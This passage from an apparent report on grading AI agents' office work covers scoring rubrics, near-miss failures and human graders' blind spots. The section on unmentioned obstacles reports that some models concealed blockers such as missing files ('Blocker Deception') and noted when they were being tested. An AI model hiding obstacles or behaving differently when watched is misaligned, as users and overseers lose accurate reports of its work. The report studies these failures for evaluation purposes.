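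Real failures aren't independent. An agent that misreads the workbook may get several slides wrong in the same deliverable. The agent in the example would pass 95% of the time if all its failures coincided, and 50% of the time if no two ever occurred in the same deliverable. The 60% figure lies between these limits, and a team has to count how many of its own agent's deliverables pass to know where that agent falls.

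Park and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 passed 87.5% of the WordEval tasks that ask for a single edit and 84.4% of those that combine several. The combined requests contain an average of 3.3 edits, so if each edit failed independently at the single-edit rate, the model would pass roughly 64% of them. The actual pass rate may be higher partly because the edits in the combined requests were easier than average, but the failures probably also clustered in the same requests. Interference between edits lowers the pass rate, as in the layout examples, where edits that succeed alone fail together.

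An all-or-nothing test becomes stricter when its list adds new demands, but not when an existing demand is split into smaller ones. If "covers all three measures for all five depots" is split into fifteen requirements, the deck still needs the same fifteen figures. An agent that passes 60% of the time on a list of ten requirements may be more reliable than one that passes 70% of the time on a list of four, so a pass rate should always be reported with the number of requirements.

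A bigger loss is that every failure counts the same. The deck with a driver's name in the notes fails, and so does one with 41 words on a slide, even though the director would be angry about the name and might never notice the word count.

### What a weighted score adds up

Weights are meant to solve this. Suppose the parcel rubric gives three points each for covering all the measures, matching the workbook and naming no driver. It gives two points each for correcting the Leeds figure and leaving the rest of the workbook alone, and one each for the slide count, the word limit and the native charts. The handsome deck with the driver's name then scores 13 out of 16, or 81%.

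Another deck, with seven slides, too many words on one of them and charts pasted in as pictures, also scores 13. The director could fix that deck quickly and would lose nothing if the board saw it unfixed. The two decks score the same because the points are added together, so good charts can make up for a privacy breach. Authors can prevent this by making some requirements compulsory, so that breaking one sets the score to zero or caps it. They then have to decide in advance which breaches are inexcusable, which is most of what a client would want to know.

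An agent can therefore get a high partial score and still have its work rejected. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested agents on tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% of the rubric. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), a follow-up that tested six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, found that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

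Scores can disagree with comparisons as well. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page from November 2026, gives both kinds of result for AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of knowledge work. Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's own Opus 5.5 had nearly the same rubric scores, 61.8% and 61.2%. In the comparisons, Opus 5.5 leads with an Elo rating of 1800 to 1611, which on the usual scale means it would win about three times in four. Most likely, graders comparing outputs reward qualities the rubric doesn't list, though they may also reward qualities that have little to do with the task.

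### Whether a client would accept the work

The Remote Labor Index does not use a list. Mazeika and colleagues, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, collected 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on the platform Upwork. Each project has a brief, input files and a deliverable produced by a professional. The median price was $200. The work includes product design, animation, architecture, audio and data analysis.

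The team first tried a separate rubric for each project but gave up on it because a deliverable, especially in design, could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards. For example, one project described by the Center for AI Safety asks for a 3D model of a client's engagement ring, redrawn with a marquise-cut stone, with renders in rose and yellow gold. A rubric made from that brief would cover the stone, the model and the metals, but probably not the prongs that hold the stone. Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier AI models, but its prongs had a crude rounded shape, and the Center judged that a client would not accept it as finished work.

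Graders on the project therefore study the brief, the input files and the professional's deliverable, then look through the AI's files on a web platform that can display dozens of formats. They have up to 20 minutes. They imagine a reasonable client, to keep their own tastes out of it, and choose one of three answers, with a written reason:

1. The AI's work satisfies the brief less well than the professional's or is of much lower quality, so the client would reject it.
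2. It satisfies the brief as well as the professional's, and the client would accept it.
3. The same as 2, and its overall quality is higher.

Three people grade each deliverable and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects that get a 2 or a 3. The researchers also audit every AI deliverable that the graders accept. This guards against false passes, but it can only lower the rate, because it does not reverse the rejection of good work.

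Work that is slightly worse than the professional's but still good enough for the client fits neither 1 nor 2 on the scale, so graders have to decide for themselves whether to score it by comparison with the professional's work or by whether the client would accept it. This gap mattered little when the work was plainly bad, such as videos that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes, but it will matter more as the work improves.

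The same caution applies to the agreement figure. Mazeika and colleagues report that graders agreed 94.4% of the time on whether to accept a deliverable. But the best agent at the time succeeded on only 2.5% of projects, and graders who reject almost everything will almost always agree. When graders compared two AI deliverables and could choose either one or a tie, they agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. They picked opposite winners in only 5.9% of cases, so in most disagreements one grader chose a winner and another chose a tie. The researchers expected agreement on acceptance to fall as the work became more complex.

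Agents have since improved. The Center for AI Safety scored Fable 5 at 15.8% in 2026, and by November Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, 21.3% for Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Some of the rise comes from better harnesses, such as the one in the Fable 5 test, where a second agent reviewed each deliverable as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the benchmark's leaderboard, gives no confidence intervals, but with 240 projects, a score near 41% has a margin of roughly six points either way. The difference between the Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scores amounts to about one project.

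An acceptance rate is easy for outsiders to understand but also easy to overinterpret. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks in benchmarks of this kind are well defined and relatively self-contained, so high scores would not mean that agents could do a whole job. The rate doesn't measure instruction fidelity either, because a reasonable client often accepts work with small breaches and rejects faithful work that looks amateurish.

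### Which verdict suits which question

A team deciding whether a new version of an agent is better than the old one should compare their work in pairs, especially while both versions fail most of the time. In the first tests by Mazeika and colleagues, the best agent completed about six projects and the worst about two, too few to judge either agent well. Pairwise comparisons gave these agents 509 and 411 Elo points, a gap that corresponds to the best agent beating the worst about 64% of the time.

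Someone choosing between an agent and a freelancer wants to know whether a client would accept the result. A developer looking for gradual improvement can use a weighted score, as long as the result for each requirement is shown beside the total. A manager who wants to send out an agent's work without rereading it needs to know how often that work meets every requirement, because a single breach can cause trouble.

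Having graders first record a verdict on each requirement keeps most of these options open. The all-or-nothing result and the weighted score can both be calculated from those verdicts, and readers who dislike the weights can change them. But nobody can tell from a win or an acceptance which requirements the work met. After finishing the list, graders can also say whether a reasonable client would accept the work, which takes little extra effort. Deliverables where that answer conflicts with the result from the list deserve a second look, because either the grader made a mistake, or the list omits something that matters to clients or includes something that doesn't.

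## Failures that look like success

The parcel company's deck is a near miss. It looks handsome and complete, but it breaks one requirement by including a driver's name in the speaker notes, which are easy to overlook. Near misses can do more harm than obvious failures, such as a blank document, because people are more likely to send them to the board.

Sorting near misses by what hides the fault shows graders where to look. A grader who checks every figure against its source will catch a misquoted number but not a list whose bullets are typed characters instead of list formatting, and one who also tests every list can still overlook a missing file.

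### Right on the page, wrong in the file

Park and colleagues use an invented example to explain WordEval. A user asks for a bulleted list, and the agent types a bullet character in front of each paragraph. A program that searches the document for the right words would pass the result. Like typed numbers, the bullets look right on a printout and cause trouble only when someone edits the list.

Agents made similar mistakes in the benchmark itself. In one task involving page numbers in a header, an agent's document looked nearly identical to the correct one, with an image similarity score of at least 0.999 out of 1. Most of the human graders still rejected it, and the benchmark's program found that the header had the wrong style.

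Checking an object's settings in Word can also miss a failure. In some tasks that asked for a visual effect on a picture, Claude Opus 5 produced files that lacked the image layer Word normally saves for the effect, even though Word listed the effect as present. Park and colleagues found this by inspecting the files' XML, which few graders would think to do.

Opus 5, the best agent tested, produced 59 documents that were valid files but failed a check. The most common error, found in 23 of them, was a wrong setting on the requested object, such as the wrong numbering format for footnotes. A grader who checked only that the footnotes existed would miss this. Another 20 documents had the wrong structure, and only seven lacked something the instruction asked for.

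### A sound table with the wrong figures

Liu and colleagues describe a task that asks for six editable slides based on a financial report from the chip company NVIDIA. Claude Sonnet 5, running in the Claude Code harness, put the results in a real, editable table. The table gives the gross margin as 64.0%, but the report has 64.6%. The previous year's operating expenses and operating income are also wrong, as are comparisons that depend on the miscopied values.

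This slide would pass a check that the file opens, the deck has six slides and the table is native. A reader who knows the industry would also accept it, because 64.0% is a believable margin. The grader can catch the error only by looking up each figure in the report.

Liu and colleagues classified the failures of eleven combinations of model and harness on EvoCowork, eight of them on all 240 tasks and three on half the tasks. Wrong facts and calculations were the most common faults inside the files for all eleven, affecting 15% to 56% of tasks. Invalid native structure was second for nine of them, affecting 5% to 22%.

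### Something left in, something left out

A grader can confirm that a deck contains a chart by finding one, but has to look everywhere a name could be to confirm that it contains no drivers' names. This makes a broken prohibition easy to miss, especially when the forbidden thing is inside an object that the instruction asked for.

In another EvoCowork task, the agent had to build a workbook comparing washing machines, with a picture of each cropped from five source documents. The instruction ruled out text from the marketing posters. GLM 5.3, also running in Claude Code, delivered five pictures, but one included part of a promotional badge and another included a blue banner with text. A grader who counted the pictures would find the required five, and searching the workbook's text would turn up nothing, because the words are part of the images. The grader would have to enlarge each picture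 and look at its edges to see the errors.

Omissions are hard to notice because the grader has nothing to look at. Liu and colleagues ran a task that required five files for planning a cafeteria's meals, once with a basic harness and once with a version revised using feedback from earlier tasks. Both runs hit the limit on how much text the model could process. By then the basic harness had saved all five files, but the revised one had saved only four and never delivered the meal-preparation calendar.

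Someone who judged each of the four files on its merits could pass them all. Counting the files can also mislead if the agent has left a draft or a script in the folder. The reliable method is to list the required files from the instruction before opening the folder, then check them off by name.

EvoCowork's scoring gave the four-file package a zero. That is harsh if the cafeteria manager could use the menus without the calendar, but reasonable if the kitchen staff work from the calendar. The manager can't tell from the score alone which files are usable.

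Missing files also distort comparisons between agents, because a file that doesn't exist can't contain a wrong figure. Of the eleven configurations, GLM 5.3 in the OpenCode harness had the lowest rate of wrong facts and calculations, at 15% of tasks, but it also failed to deliver at least one required file in 55% of tasks. When the revised harnesses delivered more files than the basic one, their rates of factual and structural errors rose, partly because there was more to check.

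### Damage outside the requested edit

An agent that makes the requested change may also alter something else. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures how much of a document survives a long series of edits. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52 from Microsoft Research, uses real plain-text documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation.

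The method needs no reference answers, because every edit can be reversed. In one task, the model splits a non-profit's accounts into a file for each expense category. In a fresh session, the same model merges those files back into one ledger in date order. If it has made no mistakes, the result matches the original. The researchers chained ten of these round trips, or 20 edits, and compared the document with the original after each one.

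Each field has its own comparison program, so that the score reflects changes in meaning. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score sharply, but writing 200 g as 0.2 kg makes no difference.

The 19 models tested lost half the score on average over 20 edits. The three best, all from early 2026, lost about a quarter.

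| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with at least one sudden large loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55% |

Individual documents lost most of their score in sudden drops, although the averages fell slowly. Laban and colleagues found that drops of at least ten points in a single round trip account for more than 80% of the total loss for each of the three models. In many other rounds the document came back almost perfect. A manager who checks the first two edits carefully, finds nothing wrong and stops checking could therefore miss most of the damage. Early scores were also a poor guide to which model would do better. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 had almost the same score after two edits (91.5 and 91.1), but after 20 they had 48.3 and 64.1.

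Weaker models mainly deleted content, which a grader can often detect by counting entries before and after the edit. The best models mostly kept the entries but introduced errors into them. The grader has to compare the contents with the original to find these errors, because counting doesn't reveal them and an altered amount in a ledger looks like any other amount.

But the benchmark doesn't separate mistakes in the requested edit from damage to the rest of the document. Most of its edits reorganise the whole document, so a lost entry could be either, and the score counts both. A round trip can also hide an error. If the model puts a train ticket in the catering file, merging the files may put the ticket back where it started, and the score won't change.

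Other evidence suggests that damage of this kind is much rarer when an agent makes one limited edit with suitable tools. Of Opus 5's 59 incorrect WordEval documents, only four had a change in the wrong place and one had a change nobody had requested. In EvoCowork, no configuration changed protected content in more than 6% of tasks. These figures may understate the damage because the checks cover only what their designers listed. WordEval, for example, checks only selected properties of the surrounding document, such as the number of paragraphs.

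Microsoft later published a clarification, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. It gives the loss for strong models as roughly 19% to 34%, which matches the range for the five best models in the paper. It describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test with little human checking between steps, and points out that the study did not measure whether users got their tasks done or were satisfied. The researchers had also given four models tools for reading and writing files and running code, which lowered their final scores by six points on average. Microsoft cautions that this harness was simplified, and that commercial systems can limit the damage by verifying their work.

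These are fair limits on what the paper shows. A harness that compares each new version with the last could catch many of the errors, although the clarification gives no figures for how much such checks help. The results also depend heavily on the kind of document. 17 of the 19 models kept Python code essentially intact through 20 edits, but even the best model met the researchers' standard of 98% in only 11 of the 52 fields. Someone who has seen an agent edit code reliably can't assume it will edit a ledger reliably too.

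### Obstacles the agent does not mention

Sometimes an agent can't do part of a task, perhaps because a file is missing. If it says so, the person who gave the instruction can supply the file or change the request, but if it works around the gap without mentioning it, the deliverable looks finished. Suppose the parcel company's workbook had no complaints data for September. An agent could add up July and August, label the result "Q3 complaints" and still meet the slide count, the word limit and every formatting rule.

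OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports a tendency of this kind. The two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, which look for unwanted behaviour, and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the problem under the heading "Blocker Deception". For a grader, it hardly matters whether the model meant to deceive anyone, because the omission is misleading either way.

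The grader has to work out what the agent needed to support each claim and check whether the agent had it, which here means looking for September in the workbook. A log of the agent's actions can also help, because it may show a failed attempt to open a file. Reading the agent's closing message won't reveal what it leaves out, and checking that the slides agree with one another won't reveal the gap either, since they may all repeat the same incomplete total.

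OpenAI says that instructions it added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. A user could try something similar by asking the agent to list everything it couldn't find or finish. The answer still deserves some checking. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that, according to the system card, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing when it was being tested. If it behaves better when it suspects a test, it may report obstacles less reliably in ordinary work.

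Developers can't count on users to report what the agent left out. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used an AI model to label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The model found a failure in 63% of the conversations, and in 79% of those the user gave no open sign that anything was wrong. These were chat replies rather than finished files, and most users wrote only one message, so they had no later message in which to complain. In longer conversations, users gave no open sign of about half of the failures.

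Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the original requests. They failed much less often, and most of the remaining failures were again invisible. That second result means little, because the original users never saw the new answers and so couldn't object. The older conversations are better evidence that a lack of complaints is a poor measure of quality.

### Code that passes its tests

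The same problem is easier to measure in software, because programmers already use automatic tests to decide whether code works. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has compared such test results with the judgment of people who read the code.

For *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR gave an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the projects' own tests on 38% of the tasks. METR's staff reviewed code that had passed and judged none of it ready to add to the project as it stood. The main computation was often right, but the agent had written too few tests of its own, left out documentation or ignored the project's formatting rules.

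In a larger follow-up, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three software projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents dating from mid-2024 to late 2025. METR estimated that maintainers would reject about half of the changes that had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers also reviewed changes written by people that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR adjusted its estimate for this, to avoid counting the maintainers' strictness or inconsistency as faults in the agents' work.

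The agents had only one attempt. A human programmer would normally get comments from the maintainer and submit a better version, so the result doesn't mean that half of the work was useless. Not every rejection is a failure of instruction fidelity, either. Code that ignores a project's written formatting rules breaks a standing instruction, as does a slide that ignores the parcel company's style guide, but clumsy code that follows all the rules is only poor in quality. With office files too, a test can be correct about everything it checks and still leave out much of what a reviewer cares about.

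### Why experts reject deliverables, and how serious the faults are

GDPval provides similar evidence, although its published results concern models from 2025. Patwardhan and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 lost mostly because they hadn't fully followed the instructions. Only GPT-5 lost more often because of formatting than instruction-following.

Some of those failures were obvious. Gemini and Grok often promised a file but didn't provide it, ignored the reference data, or used the wrong format. An expert with an hour to spend would notice a missing file, but someone who read only the closing message might not. All four models sometimes invented data or miscalculated, though GPT-5 and Grok did so least often.

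GPT-5's formatting errors show that an agent can deliver faulty work because it never looks at the result. More than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. Researchers then prompted the model to turn its files into images and inspect them before submitting, and to avoid special characters that display badly on some computers. The squares disappeared. The agent inspected its deliverables as images in 97% of runs, up from 15%, and its win rate rose by five percentage points. Serious formatting errors in PowerPoint files fell less, from 86% to 64%.

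A lost comparison doesn't show how bad the work was, so Patwardhan and colleagues took GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to a human professional's and asked other experts in the same occupations to rate how badly they had failed. Roughly half the ratings were "acceptable but weaker", meaning a client could have used the work. About 29% were "bad", meaning unfit for use, or "catastrophic". Only about 3% were catastrophic, meaning the work would do real harm, such as by giving a wrong diagnosis or advising fraud. In the remaining 23%, the second expert disagreed with the first and thought the model's work was better than the human's.

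Most of these losses were not disasters, and some may not have been losses at all. But 3% is a high rate if nobody checks the work. A company that sent out a hundred such deliverables unread would expect about three to be dangerous, and those three might look fine. The percentages apply only to deliverables that lost a comparison, so the rate for all of GPT-5's work is probably lower, though a deliverable can win on other grounds and still contain a dangerous error.

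### When a small deviation should count as failure

Graders can avoid many arguments by recording separately whether the work broke a requirement and how much that matters. A slide with 41 words breaks a requirement for fewer than 40, however little the director cares. How much it matters depends on where the text will be used. An online application form, for example, may reject an answer that is one word too long. If the grader passed the longer text without noting the extra word because it seemed trivial, nobody can correct that judgment later.

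The size of an error is a poor guide to its importance. The gross margin on the NVIDIA slide is wrong by 0.6 percentage points, or slightly less than one per cent of the true value. That error falls within the tolerance of about one per cent either side that Benchek and colleagues allow for investment returns in their sample banking task. A tolerance makes sense for a figure that the agent has to calculate, but not for one it only had to copy, unless the instruction allowed rounding.

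There are also deviations that hardly anyone would call failures. In one WordEval task, the benchmark's program counted a document as incorrect because Opus 5 had put an invisible character into the expressions "sin x" and "ln x". The character is a standard mathematical symbol for applying a function and doesn't change how the equation looks. A grader who is unsure can ask whether a deviation would affect the reader, a colleague who edits the file later, or another program that processes it. Typed bullets, for example, affect the colleague. If the grader can't think of anyone or anything the invisible character would affect, the check is probably stricter than the instruction.

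That question shouldn't excuse an agent for breaking an explicit requirement. The director who wants fewer than 40 words on a slide doesn't have to give the agent a reason, and may have one the grader can't guess, such as a board member with poor eyesight. The question is more useful for implied requirements, where the rubric's author has decided what the director must have meant. In those cases, the author should have to show that the deviation matters to someone.

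Agents' scores on a strict standard should also be compared with people's. The three volunteers who did the WordEval tasks by hand met the same standard on 82.8% of them on average, compared with 87.1% for Opus 5. The standard may still be right, since a wrong footnote style is an error whether a person or an agent chose it. But a manager who rejects an agent for failing one task in eight should know that experienced staff might fail more often, and that their work also needs checking.

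A small deviation is more serious when it is likely to be repeated or when the agent doesn't report it. An agent that types one total over a formula will probably do it again, and a colleague may build next quarter's workbook on top of this one. If the agent exceeds the word limit and says that it couldn't fit all five depots into 40 words, the director can cut the text or accept it, but can't make that choice without being told.

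## What graders overlook and what sways them

Someone who already knows which deliverables are faulty can test a grader by counting how often the grader accepts a faulty one (a false pass) or rejects a sound one (a false fail). Researchers have tested proofreaders and inspectors of software and spreadsheets this way for decades, and even the careful ones miss many faults.

### How many errors people find

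In an experiment Raymond Panko published in 1999, people inspected a spreadsheet for planted errors. According to *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007), individuals found 63% of them and teams of three found 83%. Panko's overview, *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016), gives an average detection rate of 60% across nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants in total. Some errors were far harder to find than others. Of 14 errors of varying complexity, half had detection rates below 40%, and three had rates below 10%.

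*Thinking is Bad* (2008), which compares error rates across several kinds of mental work, notes that inspectors in spreadsheet inspection studies looked at every formula rather than skimming. People get 95% to 98% of formulas right when they write them. Even at 98%, a workbook with 200 formulas contains four wrong ones, and an inspector who finds 60% of errors will miss one or two of them.

Planted errors might be easier or harder to find than real ones, so *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) used errors that people had made naturally. Participants knew only that their spreadsheet might contain errors. They found 54 of the 97 errors (56%), which is close to the rate for planted errors.

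Extra inspectors help less than one might expect. If three people each found 63% of the errors and missed the rest independently, together they would find about 95% (1 − 0.37³). Panko's teams found 83%, so people must tend to miss the same errors. The teams' whole gain came from pooling what members had already found alone, and discussion added nothing. *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008) reached 81% by combining the results of students who had worked separately. Graders can therefore work apart and merge their lists, but merging won't reveal a fault that none of them looked for. Omissions are especially likely to escape everyone, since Panko's inspectors found them much less often than other errors, according to *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008).

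People can also miss errors in AI-made work because they hardly check it. Participants in *TableTalk* (2025), a study of an AI assistant for building spreadsheets, did very little testing, and evaluators later found errors in their formulas.

### When faults become rare

Agents make fewer mistakes than they used to, which may make the remaining ones harder to catch. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search simulated baggage scans for forbidden objects. People missed 7% of the objects when half of the scans contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

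People are also more likely to miss the kinds of object that rarely appear. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 forbidden items. Players' detection rate was 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% for the 30 rarest, which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. By analogy, a grader who often sees wrong totals might still miss a rarer problem, such as a driver's name in a chart's data sheet.

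*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people demand more evidence before reporting a target when targets are rare, but don't reliably get worse at telling a target from its surroundings. The effect was about as strong in radiologists and security officers as in novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the published average effect may be too high.

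Applying this to agents' deliverables is an inference, because the experiments used images that people search in seconds. If the same miss rates applied, graders would overstate how much an agent had improved. If 500 of 1,000 deliverables were faulty, graders would catch 465 of them. If the agent improved until only 10 in 1,000 were faulty, they would catch seven. The true failure rate would have fallen by a factor of 50 and the reported one by a factor of 66. Users would still be much better off, since three faulty deliverables would get through instead of 35. But a long run of passes would be weaker evidence of good work than it seems, because graders would also have become less likely to report a given fault.

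The effect may be smaller in grading. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that many misses are hasty responses that people correct if they get the chance. A grader who spends an hour on a deliverable can go back and change the verdict. Caruso and colleagues also found a larger effect in experiments where people were told after every image whether they had been right, and graders seldom get that feedback.

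Without such feedback, the bias can even reverse when people sort things into categories. As clear examples of a category become scarce, people start to include doubtful ones. A grader who no longer sees wrong totals might begin to fail decks for uneven margins, so the reported failure rate would stay high even as the work improved. A team can't know in advance which way its graders will drift, so it has to keep testing them on work with known faults.

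### Confident, long and polished work

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone hides errors. They gave chatbots hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, then asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors. The researchers checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. The crowdworkers found too few factual errors overall, and missed more when the tone was assertive. They also thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer.

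In another experiment, one group of crowdworkers gave answers an overall score and a separate group marked ten types of error. A refusal to answer lowered the overall score most. Factual errors lowered it much less. So did misrepresenting material in the request, which is close to what this report calls a breach of instruction fidelity. The researchers also slipped in answers to the wrong question. Crowdworkers marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them as factually wrong more often than answers to the right question, though an answer to another question is no less likely to be true. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a general impression first and let it influence their judgment of each type of error.

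Length is harder to separate from tone. Hosking and colleagues cite a study in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to programming questions over human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. That study attributed the preference to ChatGPT's long-winded, chatty style.

These biases also affect models trained on human approval. Such training rewards errors that people miss as well as good work, which can make a model's wrong answers harder to spot. Hosking and colleagues found preliminary evidence that training on human approval makes answers more assertive.

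For finished files, the evidence about polish is less direct. Patwardhan and colleagues found that in GDPval, Claude did better than GPT-5 on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides, while GPT-5 did better on plain text. That would fit a preference for good-looking files, but the two groups of tasks also came from different occupations. GPT-5's win rate rose after better prompting, but the prompt asked for more careful checking and less verbosity as well as better formatting, so the rise doesn't settle whether polish sways graders.

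*AI-Generated Slides* (2026) found a bias in the other direction, with students judging the source of slides by their quality. They rated lecture slides made by people and by AI about equally and couldn't reliably tell them apart, but they tended to attribute the worse slides to AI. One of the AI decks they most often mistook for human work contained a well-known web comic. A grader who thinks AI work is usually poor may therefore assume a good-looking deck was made by a professional and check it less carefully.

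An orderly account of how the agent worked can be persuasive too. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, asked 12 employees of a large technology company to judge an agent's answers to research questions, with one of three summaries of its work. People recognized 39% of the wrong answers as wrong when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with an explanation linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable.

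The ranking is tentative because the questions differed between the summaries. The researchers built an interface based on these results, and another 12 people found errors faster with it. But their accuracy hardly changed, and they were more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. A checklist can show people where to look, but they still have to open the evidence for each ticked item.

### Grading work the grader could not have done

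Agents now outperform many people at some of the tasks that people grade. Park and colleagues had three people make all the WordEval edits, then scored their documents with the same program they used for the agents' documents.

| | Single edits | Combined edits | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 83.0% | 71.9% | 81.3% |
| Person B | 90.1% | 78.1% | 88.3% |
| Person C | 82.4% | 58.3% | 78.8% |
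| Average of the three | 85.2% | 69.4% | 82.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 87.5% | 84.4% | 87.1% |

Person B beat the agent overall, but nobody matched it on requests that combined several edits. The participants had no time limit. They first worked from memory and Word's menus, and could then try again with web search or an AI tutor, as long as they did the editing themselves. Three people are too few to represent Word users, and the program rejects some documents that human graders accept. Still, a person who fails one edit in six would need some other advantage to judge the agent's edits reliably.

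Checking work is often easier than producing it. A grader can double-click a footnote mark to see whether it is real without knowing how to insert a footnote, and comparing a slide with its source is easier than designing the slide. When a single breach is enough to fail a deliverable, the grader needs to find only one clear fault, while the agent had to get everything right.

That advantage disappears when the grader has to establish that nothing is wrong. A grader can fail a report after finding one misquoted figure, but has to check every figure before passing it. Some checks require redoing the work. To judge whether a tax memo has missed a relevant exemption, the grader has to know which exemptions exist and apply them to the client's facts. A grader who misreads the instruction the same way the agent did will think the wrong result is right.

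In an earlier study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people asked an agent how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six of the 12 attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's price, so it estimated one. Three of the six people noticed, but none of those three worked out the right answer.

Weak graders can also reject good work. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 physicians and final-year medical students classified recorded heart sounds with an AI aid. While the aid was right 90% of the time, the participants were right about 81% of the time, so they must have overruled some good advice. If a grader knows less than the agent about the task, some of the "errors" they report will be correct work they didn't understand.

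### Choosing and training graders

GDPval addresses this problem by recruiting experts from the occupation concerned. Patwardhan and colleagues required them to have at least four years' experience, and the average was 14. Candidates also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. An experienced tax adviser is more likely to notice a missing deadline than a crowdworker who has only the memo to go on.

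But experienced people still make slips. *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) reports an experiment that compared the error rates of three groups building spreadsheets: undergraduates, business students with little spreadsheet experience, and business students with at least 250 hours of it. The rates did not differ significantly. The experiment tested building rather than checking, but the result is consistent with the finding that professionals also miss rare targets. Experts are worth paying for when a verdict depends on knowing the field, but they still need a list of requirements and a reason to look in the speaker notes.

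A qualification test can screen out people who don't check carefully, provided it tests the right skill. Hosking and colleagues accepted only crowdworkers with perfect approval ratings and included answers to the wrong question as an attention check. The crowdworkers rated those answers lower more than 97% of the time, so they were paying attention, but they still overlooked factual errors. A better test for grading agents' work would use real files with faults that graders can find only by opening a chart's data or looking up a source. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that people differ in how well they find rare things, so some of those faults should be rare.

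The test also has to be long enough. A grader who finds 60% of faults in the long run will, by luck, find at least eight out of ten about one time in six. With 50 faults of similar difficulty, the same grader would almost never reach 80%. The test should also include deliverables with no faults, or a candidate could pass by rejecting everything.

In a calibration round, graders judge the same few deliverables, then compare their verdicts and reasons before the main grading begins. This is most useful for settling standards. One participant in the Grunde-McLaughlin study asked for all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, noticed that the agent had found only five of the six, and decided that was good enough. Another grader might fail the list for the omission, so graders need to agree on what "all" means before grading a hundred lists.

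The evidence for calibrating graders is mostly indirect. Hosking and colleagues suggest that precise instructions, several examples and a trained group of graders would reduce the influence of first impressions, but they didn't test this. The research on rare targets suggests including plenty of faulty deliverables in the practice set. If nearly every practice deliverable is sound, and graders are told so each time, they may learn to expect no faults.

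### Planted faults and shorter sessions

Airports in many countries keep testing screeners after training, using software that adds a fake image of a weapon to some of the bags on the monitor and tells screeners it was fake when they report it. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. Adding 50 displays with feedback, either scattered among the others or grouped in the middle, helped students find more of the real targets without raising more false alarms.

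In a later experiment with two possible targets, planting one mostly helped people find that one. The planting seemed to help by making the target appear more common rather than through the feedback itself. A team that plants only wrong totals may train its graders mainly to find wrong totals, so the planted faults should cover the kinds that agents produce.

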